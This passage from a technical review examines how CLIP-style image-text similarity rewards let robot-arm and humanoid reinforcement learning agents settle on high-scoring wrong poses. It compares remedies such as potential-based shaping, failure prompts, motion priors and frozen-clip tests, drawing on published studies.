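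With the success signal restored, adding the LIV or CLIP score hurt performance much less than in the TADPoLe study, where CLIP cut the average by more than half. Agents trained on the success signal alone averaged 37%, compared with 28% for agents that also received the LIV score and 38% for agents that also received the CLIP score.

The weight of the score probably explains much of the difference. Fu and colleagues used a weight of 0.05. If Luo and colleagues added the cosine without scaling it, it had ten times as much weight relative to the success signal as in Fu and colleagues' study. Fu and colleagues found that larger weights usually made agents worse, though a weight small enough to avoid this may also be too small to help. The studies also used different learning algorithms and CLIP models, which could explain some of the difference.

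### The arm that stops short

Fu and colleagues also describe two arms that failed. The door-opening arm mentioned earlier, which moved as if the door were already open, never succeeded during training. The arm meant to close a window moved near it and stopped without touching the handle.

These are the clearest published descriptions of an arm hovering near its object, but Fu and colleagues don't give the scores of the final poses. Their evidence that failures can score high comes from a separate test of 50 attempts each by an expert, an untrained agent and an agent trained for only 100,000 steps. The partly trained agent moved the arm around but never completed the task. Its scores still overlapped heavily with the expert's, and at some moments they equaled or exceeded the expert's scores in its success state.

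Together, the two findings are good evidence that high-scoring failures exist and that an arm can reach them. But we don't have both a description of the pose and the score it earned for any single agent. The partly trained agent may have passed through its high-scoring positions without learning to hold them.

Hiding the arm should remove this loophole. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) did this in *RL-VLM-F*, where they tested CLIP as a baseline for their own method. Their method asks a large vision-language model (one that can discuss images in words) to choose which of two images is closer to the goal. In three Meta-World tasks, they made the robot transparent, so the images showed the drawer, ball or cube but no gripper. They also started the gripper near the object and moved the camera so the object appeared near the center.

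These conditions favored CLIP, and they excluded the success signal, so the agents learned from the CLIP score alone. Even so, they solved only CartPole out of the seven tasks in the study.

With a transparent arm, hovering can't raise the score, because the image changes only when the object does. The failures on those three tasks therefore need another explanation. Until the agent bumps into the drawer, every frame looks the same and gets the same score, so the agent learns nothing about where to go. Once the drawer moves, the score still has to rise as the drawer opens, but the researchers found that it rose only erratically.

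The other three tasks involve materials that bend or flow: folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling it. The robot is capable of these too. For the water task, Wang and colleagues report that agents trained with rival methods, including CLIP, either left the glass where it was or moved it and spilled a lot, but they don't specify which agents did which. A glass that never moves would be a static configuration if its frames scored well, but they report no scores for it.

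CLIP may do somewhat better than these results suggest. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports rerunning the CLIP baseline with Wang and colleagues' code and the same Meta-World task descriptions. Both CLIP and the video scorer RoboCLIP did better than in the original study.

### Does the score rise as the object moves?

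An agent can learn from a score only if the score rises on the way to the goal. Zhang and colleagues built a small benchmark to check this without training anything. They took the frames at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion from six successful attempts in the ManiSkill simulator, and scored each frame against a sentence describing the end state, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open". In two of the episodes a robot opens a drawer. In the other four, a robot pushes a cube, stacks cubes, inserts a peg, or, in the case of a four-legged robot, walks to a target. Each episode has three steps from one frame to the next, which gives 18 in total.

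The score rose on 13 of the 18 steps, but it rose throughout in only two of the six episodes. A score that ignored the task would rise on about half of the steps by chance, so 13 is better than chance, but not by much. The researchers say the score rose reliably for the drawer and the four-legged robot, but those tasks make up three of the episodes, so the score must have fallen at some point in at least one of the three.

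Even 13 is a generous figure for CLIP, because the score included the penalty for resembling the first frame. The first frame resembles itself perfectly, so every later frame gets a smaller penalty, which helps the score rise on the first step of each episode. It also helps the score rise on a direct jump from 0% to 100%, which the score detected in all six episodes. Plain CLIP similarity might have done worse on both the steps and the jumps.

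The peg shows why small objects are hard. It is about 2 cm across, and the benchmark's CLIP model, ViT-B/32, takes a 224-by-224-pixel image. At that size the peg is about 7 pixels across. Each pixel covers nearly 3 mm, so pushing the peg in the last centimeter moves it three or four pixels. ViT-B/32 also divides the image into 49 square patches, each 32 pixels wide, before processing it. The peg fits inside one patch, and the other 48 hardly change as it slides into the hole.

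Zhang and colleagues recommend a model with smaller patches for such tasks. The peg would then fill more of its patch, but it wouldn't cover more pixels if the input image stayed the same size. Moving the camera closer would give the peg more pixels, as long as the arm didn't block the view. In a task Fu and colleagues used, where the arm pushes a small cylinder to a target, the arm sometimes hid the cylinder, the target or both from the camera.

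Three other groups plotted a score against progress during an expert's attempt. Wang and colleagues measured progress as the distance the drawer had opened, or how close the ball or cube was to its goal, and found CLIP's scores generally noisy. Fu and colleagues did the same with LIV's scores for pressing a button. *Preference VLM* (2025) includes a similar curve that follows only some of the expert's progress, and says the cosine reward is often too coarse for manipulation.

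All of these tests used successful attempts. They show that the score can dip while the robot is doing well, which makes the route to the goal less rewarding, as with policy B in the earlier worked example. They don't test whether a failing robot gets a high score. For that, the benchmark would need frames of failures, such as a gripper closed on nothing beside an untouched peg.

### Opposite sentences and half-finished tasks

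*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* contains the most direct test of wrongly high scores, though it used video games and grid worlds instead of robot arms. The researchers fine-tuned scorers built on CLIP and on X-CLIP, a version for video, using attempts by expert players. They then took attempts that matched their instructions and broke the match by playing the attempt backwards, negating the instruction, swapping the order of two sub-tasks or cutting one out. The scorers still gave these altered pairs high scores.

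The paper attributes the errors to two weaknesses of cosine similarity. One is that sentences with nearly the same words get nearly the same embedding, even if they describe opposite outcomes. The Meta-World prompts in the TADPoLe study include both "opening a drawer" and "closing a drawer". A single picture of a half-open drawer fits either sentence, so an image scorer has little basis for rewarding movement in one direction over the other.

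The second weakness is that an unfinished task can score nearly as high as a finished one. If the instruction is to pick up a tool and then repair a machine, an agent may get much of the reward just for holding the tool. Inserting a peg and moving a puck to a target also happen in stages. If gripping the peg scores almost as high as inserting it, the agent gains little by continuing.

Some of the agents trained on these scores exploited them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player must fetch a key and leave the room, agents concentrated on the easiest actions that earned rewards, such as moving in a particular direction. They received rewards across large areas of the room, even for falling off cliffs. This is better evidence of exploitation than anything published for CLIP and robot arms, since it includes both the behavior and the reward. But the game's visuals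 and goal differ from those of robot-arm tasks, and the scoring models had been fine-tuned.

These experiments again added the score to a sparse reward from the game, and agents again did worse with it. In the grid world, agents reached 24.9 on the benchmark's measure without the score and 12.4 with a scorer that looked only at the current frame. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, the figures were 16.8 and 9.4. A scorer that compared whole stretches of play did slightly better than the current-frame scorer but still worse than no scorer.

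The researchers address this by rewarding the agent only once, when its score first passes a threshold set from attempts known to be successful. They also reduce the reward for any instruction that the scorer marks as fulfilled suspiciously often. For a robot arm, this would remove the incentive to hover, because a gripper held beside a window handle would earn at most one reward. Policy A in the worked example would no longer collect 0.28 at every step. But if the wrong pose passes the threshold, the agent still gets the reward and may never receive one for the right pose.

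With the frame-by-frame scorer, the remedy raised the grid-world figure from 12.4 to 37.5 and the *Montezuma's Revenge* figure from 0.142 to 0.162, but it lowered the Crafter figure from 9.4 to 7.95.

### Scoring the change instead of the scene

Another way to tell opening from closing is to score how the image has changed since the start of the attempt. Cui, Niekum and colleagues tested this in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (2022). They recorded successful and failed attempts by a simulated robot arm to turn burner knobs and open a microwave and two cabinet doors in a kitchen. They used CLIP and two image-only models to find the recorded images that matched a goal. For goals given in words, comparing the change in the image with the change in the text worked best.

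Adeniji and colleagues turned this idea into a reward for the CLIP version of their pretraining method:

$$r_i = \big(F(s_i) - F(s_0)\big) \cdot \big(L(x) - L(x_0)\big)$$

Here $F$ and $L$ are CLIP's image and text networks, $s_i$ is the current image, $s_0$ is the first image, $x$ is the instruction and $x_0$ is its opposite, such as "close microwave" for "open microwave". The reward measures how much more the image's similarity to the instruction has increased since $s_0$ than its similarity to the opposite. An arm that only approaches the microwave makes the image more similar to both phrases. If both similarities increase equally, the reward is zero.

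That makes the method a promising answer to hovering, but the tests don't address it directly. Cui and colleagues measured how well the scores picked out images, and their best setups did 14 times better than random choice. They also used the scores as a reward for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from recorded attempts. That agent outperformed one that copied the recordings, but an agent limited to recordings has less chance to discover a pose that earns a misleadingly high score. Adeniji and colleagues report that agents pretrained with the CLIP version did reasonably well when they later learned to pick up a cup.

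Others concluded early that CLIP needed retraining for such work. According to Fu and colleagues, Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell retrained it in 2022 on a dataset made for the purpose.

### Models that answer in words

Newer vision-language models can describe a scene or answer questions about it, so they might be able to detect that a drawer is still shut. Zhang and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on their benchmark. The model wrote a caption for each frame, and a second model compared the caption with the goal sentence. Scores from the best versions of this method rose on 12 of the 18 steps, one fewer than CLIP's, and took about 400 times as long to compute per frame. Some captions described the peg as partially inserted when it was lying on the table.

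The wording of the request mattered a great deal. When the researchers asked the model to list only visibly completed actions, and allowed it to answer that there were none, it gave that answer for every frame and the score never rose.

*VLAW* (2026), a method for improving a robot's control model, uses a newer and somewhat larger relative, Qwen3-VL-4B, to judge whether a robot has succeeded. The model receives 16 frames from an attempt and outputs yes or no. Even after some fine-tuning, it marked a noticeable number of failures as successes, so *VLAW* accepts a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 hand-labeled attempts, this threshold substantially reduced the number of failures marked as successes.

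## Does a second signal stop the agent from settling on a high-scoring pose?

Even an accurate score gives the agent an incentive to hold a pose if the agent receives that score as a reward at every step. Researchers who use CLIP similarity as a supporting signal have tried to remove this incentive by changing what the score rewards or by adding another signal.

### Paying for the change in score

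Potential-based shaping goes back to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. Each state gets a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which here would be its CLIP similarity. Every move from one state to the next then adds this amount to the task reward:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the second step, once discounted, takes the same $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ away again. Every score in the middle of the episode cancels like this, so over $T$ steps the discounted sum is

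$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

A robot that reaches a pose scoring 0.28 and holds it no longer receives 0.28 per step. With a discount factor of 0.95, it instead loses 0.014 per step, and over an endless episode those losses exactly cancel what it gained by reaching the pose.

Policy A, which settled on a wrong pose and held it, therefore loses its advantage over policy B, which took 60 steps to reach the right one. If the simulator also gives a single reward of 1 when the robot reaches the true goal, B leads by the full discounted value of that reward, about 0.046, however high CLIP scores the wrong pose. B's lead was only 0.008 when Fu and colleagues' weight of 0.05 was applied to the raw score.

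Without a task reward, potential-based shaping gives the agent no reason to prefer the goal. In an endless episode, $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero, so every policy's return is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whether the robot kneels, crouches or flails.

The guarantee also depends on how episodes end. If the robot can end the episode itself, for instance by falling, the designer has to set the potential after the ending to zero. Otherwise the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ rewards the agent according to where and when it stops. A humanoid that falls at step 10 in a state scoring 0.24 would keep 0.144, while one that stands until step 100 at 0.28 would keep 0.0017, so shaping alone would teach it to fall early. If the episode instead stops only because time has run out, many learning programs estimate the reward that would have followed, and the designer should keep the last potential.

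Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that shaping is equivalent to starting the learner with different estimates of future reward. Used for shaping, CLIP similarity acts as an initial guess about which states are promising. A wrong pose that scores well will still attract the agent early in training, but experience can correct the guess because the agent doesn't keep getting rewarded for the pose.

### Reward-Zero's bonus

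Reward-Zero, the method that Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026, borrows the language of potentials without keeping the guarantee. Its potential is

$$\Phi(s) = 0.7\cos(\text{image}, \text{goal sentence}) - 0.3\cos(\text{image}, \text{first image})$$

and the reward added at each step is

$$R = r_{\text{base}} + \beta\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\Phi_t - \tau)}}\,(1 + \Delta\Phi), \qquad \Delta\Phi = \max(0, \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

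The fraction follows an S-shaped curve that switches on as the potential passes the threshold $\tau$. The recommended settings are $\tau = 0.7$, $k = 10$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

The base reward can be the potential itself, which pays for holding a pose in the ordinary way. It can also be the difference $\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$, which looks like shaping but leaves out the discount factor. Over an endless episode, the discounted sum of those differences is

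$$-\Phi_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi_t$$

This is the frame-level reward multiplied by $1-\gamma$ and shifted by a constant. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent still earns a twentieth of the score for every step it holds a pose, and policy A still beats policy B.

The bonus also rewards the robot for holding a high-scoring pose. While the robot holds the pose, $\Delta\Phi = 0$, so the last factor is 1 and the bonus continues at every step. Progress adds little, since a rise of 0.02 in the potential makes the bonus only 2% larger. The guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply to the bonus or to either form of the base reward.

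In practice, though, the bonus may almost never switch on. With ViT-B/32, the CLIP model that Zhang and colleagues used, a well-matched picture and caption have a cosine of about 0.30, which makes the first term of the potential 0.21. If the frame also has a similarity of 0.9 to the first frame, which is plausible for two pictures of one scene from one camera, the potential is −0.06 and the bonus is about 0.00025 per step. Even a frame with no resemblance to the first would get a bonus of less than 0.004. The potential would reach 0.7 only if the image matched the sentence perfectly and had nothing in common with the first frame.

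The threshold makes more sense for an earlier version of the potential, which compares a written caption of the scene with the goal sentence, because two similar sentences can easily have a cosine above 0.7. Zhang and colleagues chose the direct CLIP version for their training runs and may have kept a threshold that suited the caption version. Lowering it would activate the bonus, which would then reward the agent for staying in any pose that scores above the new threshold.

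They compared $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and found that the choice changed both success and reward. Under the formula, a bonus this small should make no visible difference at any of those settings. They may have rescaled the potential or multiplied the whole added reward by $\beta$, or the curves may have differed by chance. They also called 0.1 their default, despite recommending 0.5 elsewhere.

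The first-frame penalty could also let an agent gain more by changing the scene than by doing the task. Making the picture 0.1 less similar to the first frame raises the potential by 0.03, as much as making it 0.043 more similar to the goal sentence. That is twice the gap between the right and wrong poses in the worked example.

The training results are encouraging but narrow. Zhang and colleagues added Reward-Zero to hand-written rewards and trained agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used learning algorithm. They name only one task, AnymalC-Reach, in which a four-legged robot walks to a target. Over 2 million steps, agents with the added signal succeeded more often and trained more steadily than agents with the hand-written reward alone. They report these results as curves, without final success rates. They also claim success on tasks that hand-designed rewards could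 not solve, but don't name those tasks.

Because the hand-written reward already guides the robot to the target, the experiment can't show how Reward-Zero would perform with less guidance. The method also computed its score only at intervals (25 by default), which would further dilute any reward for holding a pose. Such a weak and infrequent score is unlikely to trap an agent, but this also limits how much the agent can learn from it.

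### Finding the first success

Shaping removes the reward for hovering but doesn't help the agent find the goal. Under shaping, Fu and colleagues' robot arm would lose a little reward at every step it stayed beside a closed door, but it would still have to open the door by accident. Their helper agent aids the search by moving the arm, so in principle the two methods complement each other.

Adeniji and colleagues avoid the problem by removing the score before training on the real task. An arm that learned to hover during pretraining no longer gets any reward for hovering, and the habit might even help, because a gripper that drifts towards handles is more likely to pull one. This works only if the real task has its own reward, which the eight humanoid poses did not.

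### Choosing among recorded movements

When there is no task reward, a motion prior limits what the agent can do rather than changing its reward. In *AnySkill*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated humanoid in two stages (this is not the Cui who tested CLIP in a simulated kitchen).

The first stage doesn't use language. A controller learns to reproduce 93 recorded clips of human movement, including walking, dancing, kicking and greeting. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish recorded movement from simulated movement, and the controller earns reward when the discriminator classifies its movement as recorded. This produces a library of short movements, each identified by a code of 64 numbers.

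In the second stage, a new policy learns one sentence at a time. Six times a second it picks a code, and the controller carries out that movement for five of its own steps. The policy never drives the joints directly. Its reward is

$$r = \omega_c\cos(\text{image}, \text{sentence}) + \omega_s\, e^{-4\lVert z - \hat z\rVert}$$

where $z$ is the chosen code, $\hat z$ is a code drawn at random from the recorded movements, and the two weights $\omega$ set the balance. The second term discourages codes unlike anything in the recordings, where the controller might behave strangely.

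Twenty-four paid raters scored the results from 0 to 10 for five descriptions, including "raise two arms" and "legs off the ground, wave hands". The table also gives the CLIP score, which appears to be the cosine similarity multiplied by 100. Every version uses the same kind of imitation-trained controller.

| Version | Task success | Naturalness | Physical plausibility | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
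| Full method | 6.16 | 6.23 | 6.93 | 24.18 |
| No early resets | 5.05 | 4.88 | 5.31 | 21.89 |
| Original sentences, not rewritten | 3.06 | 4.48 | 5.96 | 20.76 |
| VideoCLIP, a video model, in place of CLIP | 2.37 | 4.90 | 6.41 | 21.35 |
| VLM-RM's reward | 3.15 | 4.36 | 5.17 | 19.46 |
| CLIP features averaged over frames | 5.09 | 5.96 | 6.70 | 20.25 |
| Added reward for speed | 2.73 | 4.42 | 5.22 | 18.39 |

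The motion prior did not guarantee natural movement. With VLM-RM's reward, the humanoid chose from movements that people had made, but raters gave it only 4.36 for naturalness. A policy can combine natural movements in unnatural ways, and raters may also give a lower score to a humanoid that is doing the wrong thing.

The VideoCLIP version is the best evidence that a prior can make a wrong behavior look acceptable. Its physical plausibility was 6.41, close to the full method's, but its task success was the lowest in the table. Its CLIP score was also higher than that of the version with averaged features, though only by about 0.011 in cosine terms, even though that version's task success was more than twice as high. When the humanoid had to interact with objects such as a soccer ball, its CLIP score was slightly higher than in the main test, but its success rating fell by 0.74.

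VLM-RM's low rating is weaker evidence about CLIP rewards in general. The version that Cui and colleagues tested adjusts the sentence embedding to remove details about the agent, much as goal-baseline regularization does. Rocamonde and colleagues had found that mild regularization made little difference to trained agents. It is unclear whether the tested version kept the term that pulls the policy towards recorded movements. If it didn't, that term could account for much of the gap. The table also has no agent trained on CLIP similarity without the controller, so it can't show how much the motion prior contributed.

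Adding a reward for speed gave the second-worst success rating. A reward unrelated to the description can pull the humanoid away from it. One of the five descriptions, for example, was "sit down, bent torso, legs folded at knees", which conflicts with moving fast.

The early resets were meant to free the policy from poor solutions. Training restarts the humanoid if its head drops below 15 cm, and restarts it with 80% probability after eight decreases in CLIP similarity. Cui and colleagues describe these decreases as consecutive, but their pseudocode doesn't restart the count when the score rises. Neither version of the similarity rule would reset a humanoid that holds perfectly still, because its score never decreases. The pseudocode's version would often reset a walking humanoid, because its score rises and falls with each stride.

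Cui and colleagues got their biggest single gain from having GPT-4, a language model, rewrite descriptions so that each named one pose visible in a single frame, in fewer than eight words. Without the rewriting, success fell by half. They note that "do yoga" covers too many poses to settle on one, and that the humanoid may not finish "walk in a circle" because images give too little guidance about direction. GPT-4 also gave lower scores to sentences that describe a sequence.

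This rewording makes the reward clearer partly by dropping the tasks that a frame-level reward can't teach. For example, jumping rope became "legs off the ground, wave hands". A humanoid lying on its back with its feet in the air would also match that description, and a motion prior would not prevent this if its recordings included someone lying down. A prior also wouldn't necessarily correct the sideways walk that Luo and colleagues saw under a video scorer, since sidestepping is a natural movement.

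### Constraints written as code

*GROVE* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later project by the same lead researchers, adds information that pictures lack. A language model turns the instruction into precise physical constraints, and a vision-language model evaluates whether the movement matches the instruction and looks natural. The language model uses these evaluations to revise the constraints over several rounds.

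For kneeling, a constraint might require both knees to be within 5 cm of the floor. That would rule out a raised knee that looks grounded from the camera, and a crouch that scores about as well as a kneel. The constraint works because the simulator tracks the height of each knee.

However, if the vision-language model classifies a crouch as kneeling, nothing in the feedback loop prompts a tighter constraint. Each signal can correct the other only where their errors differ. If the language model writes "lower the hips" for kneeling and the scorer gives crouches high scores, a crouch satisfies both signals.

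GROVE also avoids rendering by using a small network, Pose2CLIP, to predict the image features directly from the agent's pose. This removes the camera and the simulator's unrealistic colors from the training loop. AnySkill had used a similar network, trained on 104 million states, to make training about ten times faster. A network given only the agent's pose can't detect whether a drawer has opened, so for object tasks the constraints would have to track that.

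Cui and colleagues report 25.7% better task completion and 22.2% higher naturalness than earlier methods, with training 8.4 times faster. Those figures are for the combined system, so they don't separate the effect of the constraints from that of the visual score, but they fit the view that a second signal helps most when it comes from a different source than the pictures.

### Describing the failure

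A cheaper second signal is another sentence. Goal-baseline regularization subtracts a neutral description, whereas a negative prompt describes a specific way of failing. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Manipulation Skills through Robot Chain-of-Thought with Sparse Failure Guidance*, used such sentences for robot arms (they are not the group behind Reward-Zero). GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, first breaks an instruction into sub-goals. For a door, these include approaching the handle, grasping it, pulling it back and opening the door. People supply the failure sentences. VideoCLIP then scores short windows of video:

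$$r = \frac{P}{P + \sum_j e^{v\cdot n_j/\tau}}, \qquad P = \max_i e^{v\cdot g_i/\tau}$$

Here $v$ is the embedding of the video window, the $g_i$ are the sub-goal sentences, the $n_j$ are the failure sentences, and $\tau$ is now a scaling constant instead of a threshold.

The formula magnifies small differences in similarity. In an invented example, the only failure sentence is "the robot hand is beside a closed door" and $\tau = 0.01$. A hovering arm that scores 0.27 on its best sub-goal and 0.28 on the failure sentence gets a reward of 0.27. An arm opening the door, with scores of 0.28 and 0.26, gets a reward of 0.88. Under plain similarity to the goal, the two rewards would differ by only 0.01.

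But the formula counts only the best-matching sub-goal. An arm that stays at the handle matches "the robot hand grasps the door's handle" and can collect that reward in every window without pulling. Breaking a task into steps helps the agent get started, but it also adds intermediate poses where the agent can settle. To encourage the agent to finish, Zhang and colleagues add 100 to the final reward when GPT-4V judges from the last image that the attempt succeeded, and they train the policy to copy those attempts.

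On ten Meta-World tasks, the method's average success rate was 5.4 times that of RoboCLIP, the best of the other methods tested. Removing either the failure sentences or the sub-goals lowered success, but copying successful attempts was particularly important. When the researchers added the same copying procedure to the other methods, their own method still did better on almost all tasks. They don't describe what the arms did when they failed, so we can't tell from these results whether the failure sentences stopped any arm from hovering.

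Negative prompts also require someone to think of the failure first. Their effect depends on how well the scorer distinguishes them from the goal description, and cosine similarity distinguishes opposites poorly. They may be more useful for inspection. An engineer could score the last frames of a trained agent's episodes against the goal and several failure descriptions. If a failure description scores higher than the goal in most episodes, the agent's behavior is worth checking, even if its reward is high.

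### Scoring a frozen clip

Researchers can also test for static configurations before training. *EgoForge* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model that generates first-person videos of someone carrying out a task. It has no simulated robot and uses GPT-5.5 as the judge instead of CLIP, but the loophole is the same, because a generator could earn reward by showing the finished result without the actions that lead to it.

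The judge scored a video made by repeating the target image from start to finish. The video got 0.82 for visual match with the target, but only 0.21 for temporal causality, which covers whether events follow from one another plausibly, and 0.30 for consistency with the starting scene. Its total was 0.44, below the median of 0.68 for the model's own videos, because the judge also scored how the video got to its end.

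A related experiment compared scoring whole videos with scoring single frames. It used the Fréchet Video Distance, which is lower when generated videos are statistically closer to real ones. The distance was 218.7 without reward training. Training on whole-video rewards lowered it to 182.3, while applying an image-level method to each frame separately raised it to 231.6.

Repeating one frame could help explain the frozen dog under ViCLIP-RM, and it can also test a reward over a whole episode. An engineer repeats the highest-scoring frame of a successful attempt and compares the total reward with that of the real attempt. A reward that only scores each frame separately always gives the frozen version at least as much, so the test is more informative for rewards that combine several signals, such as Reward-Zero's, where the result is harder to work out by hand. Repeating a frame of a known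 wrong pose would also test the reward on tasks such as kneeling, where holding still is correct.

Passing the test once is not enough, because the median of 0.68 comes from a model that already makes good videos, and an untrained agent might score far below 0.44. Shen and colleagues score each candidate video relative to the others made for the same prompt, so if the frozen clip scored higher than all the others, training would push the model towards it.
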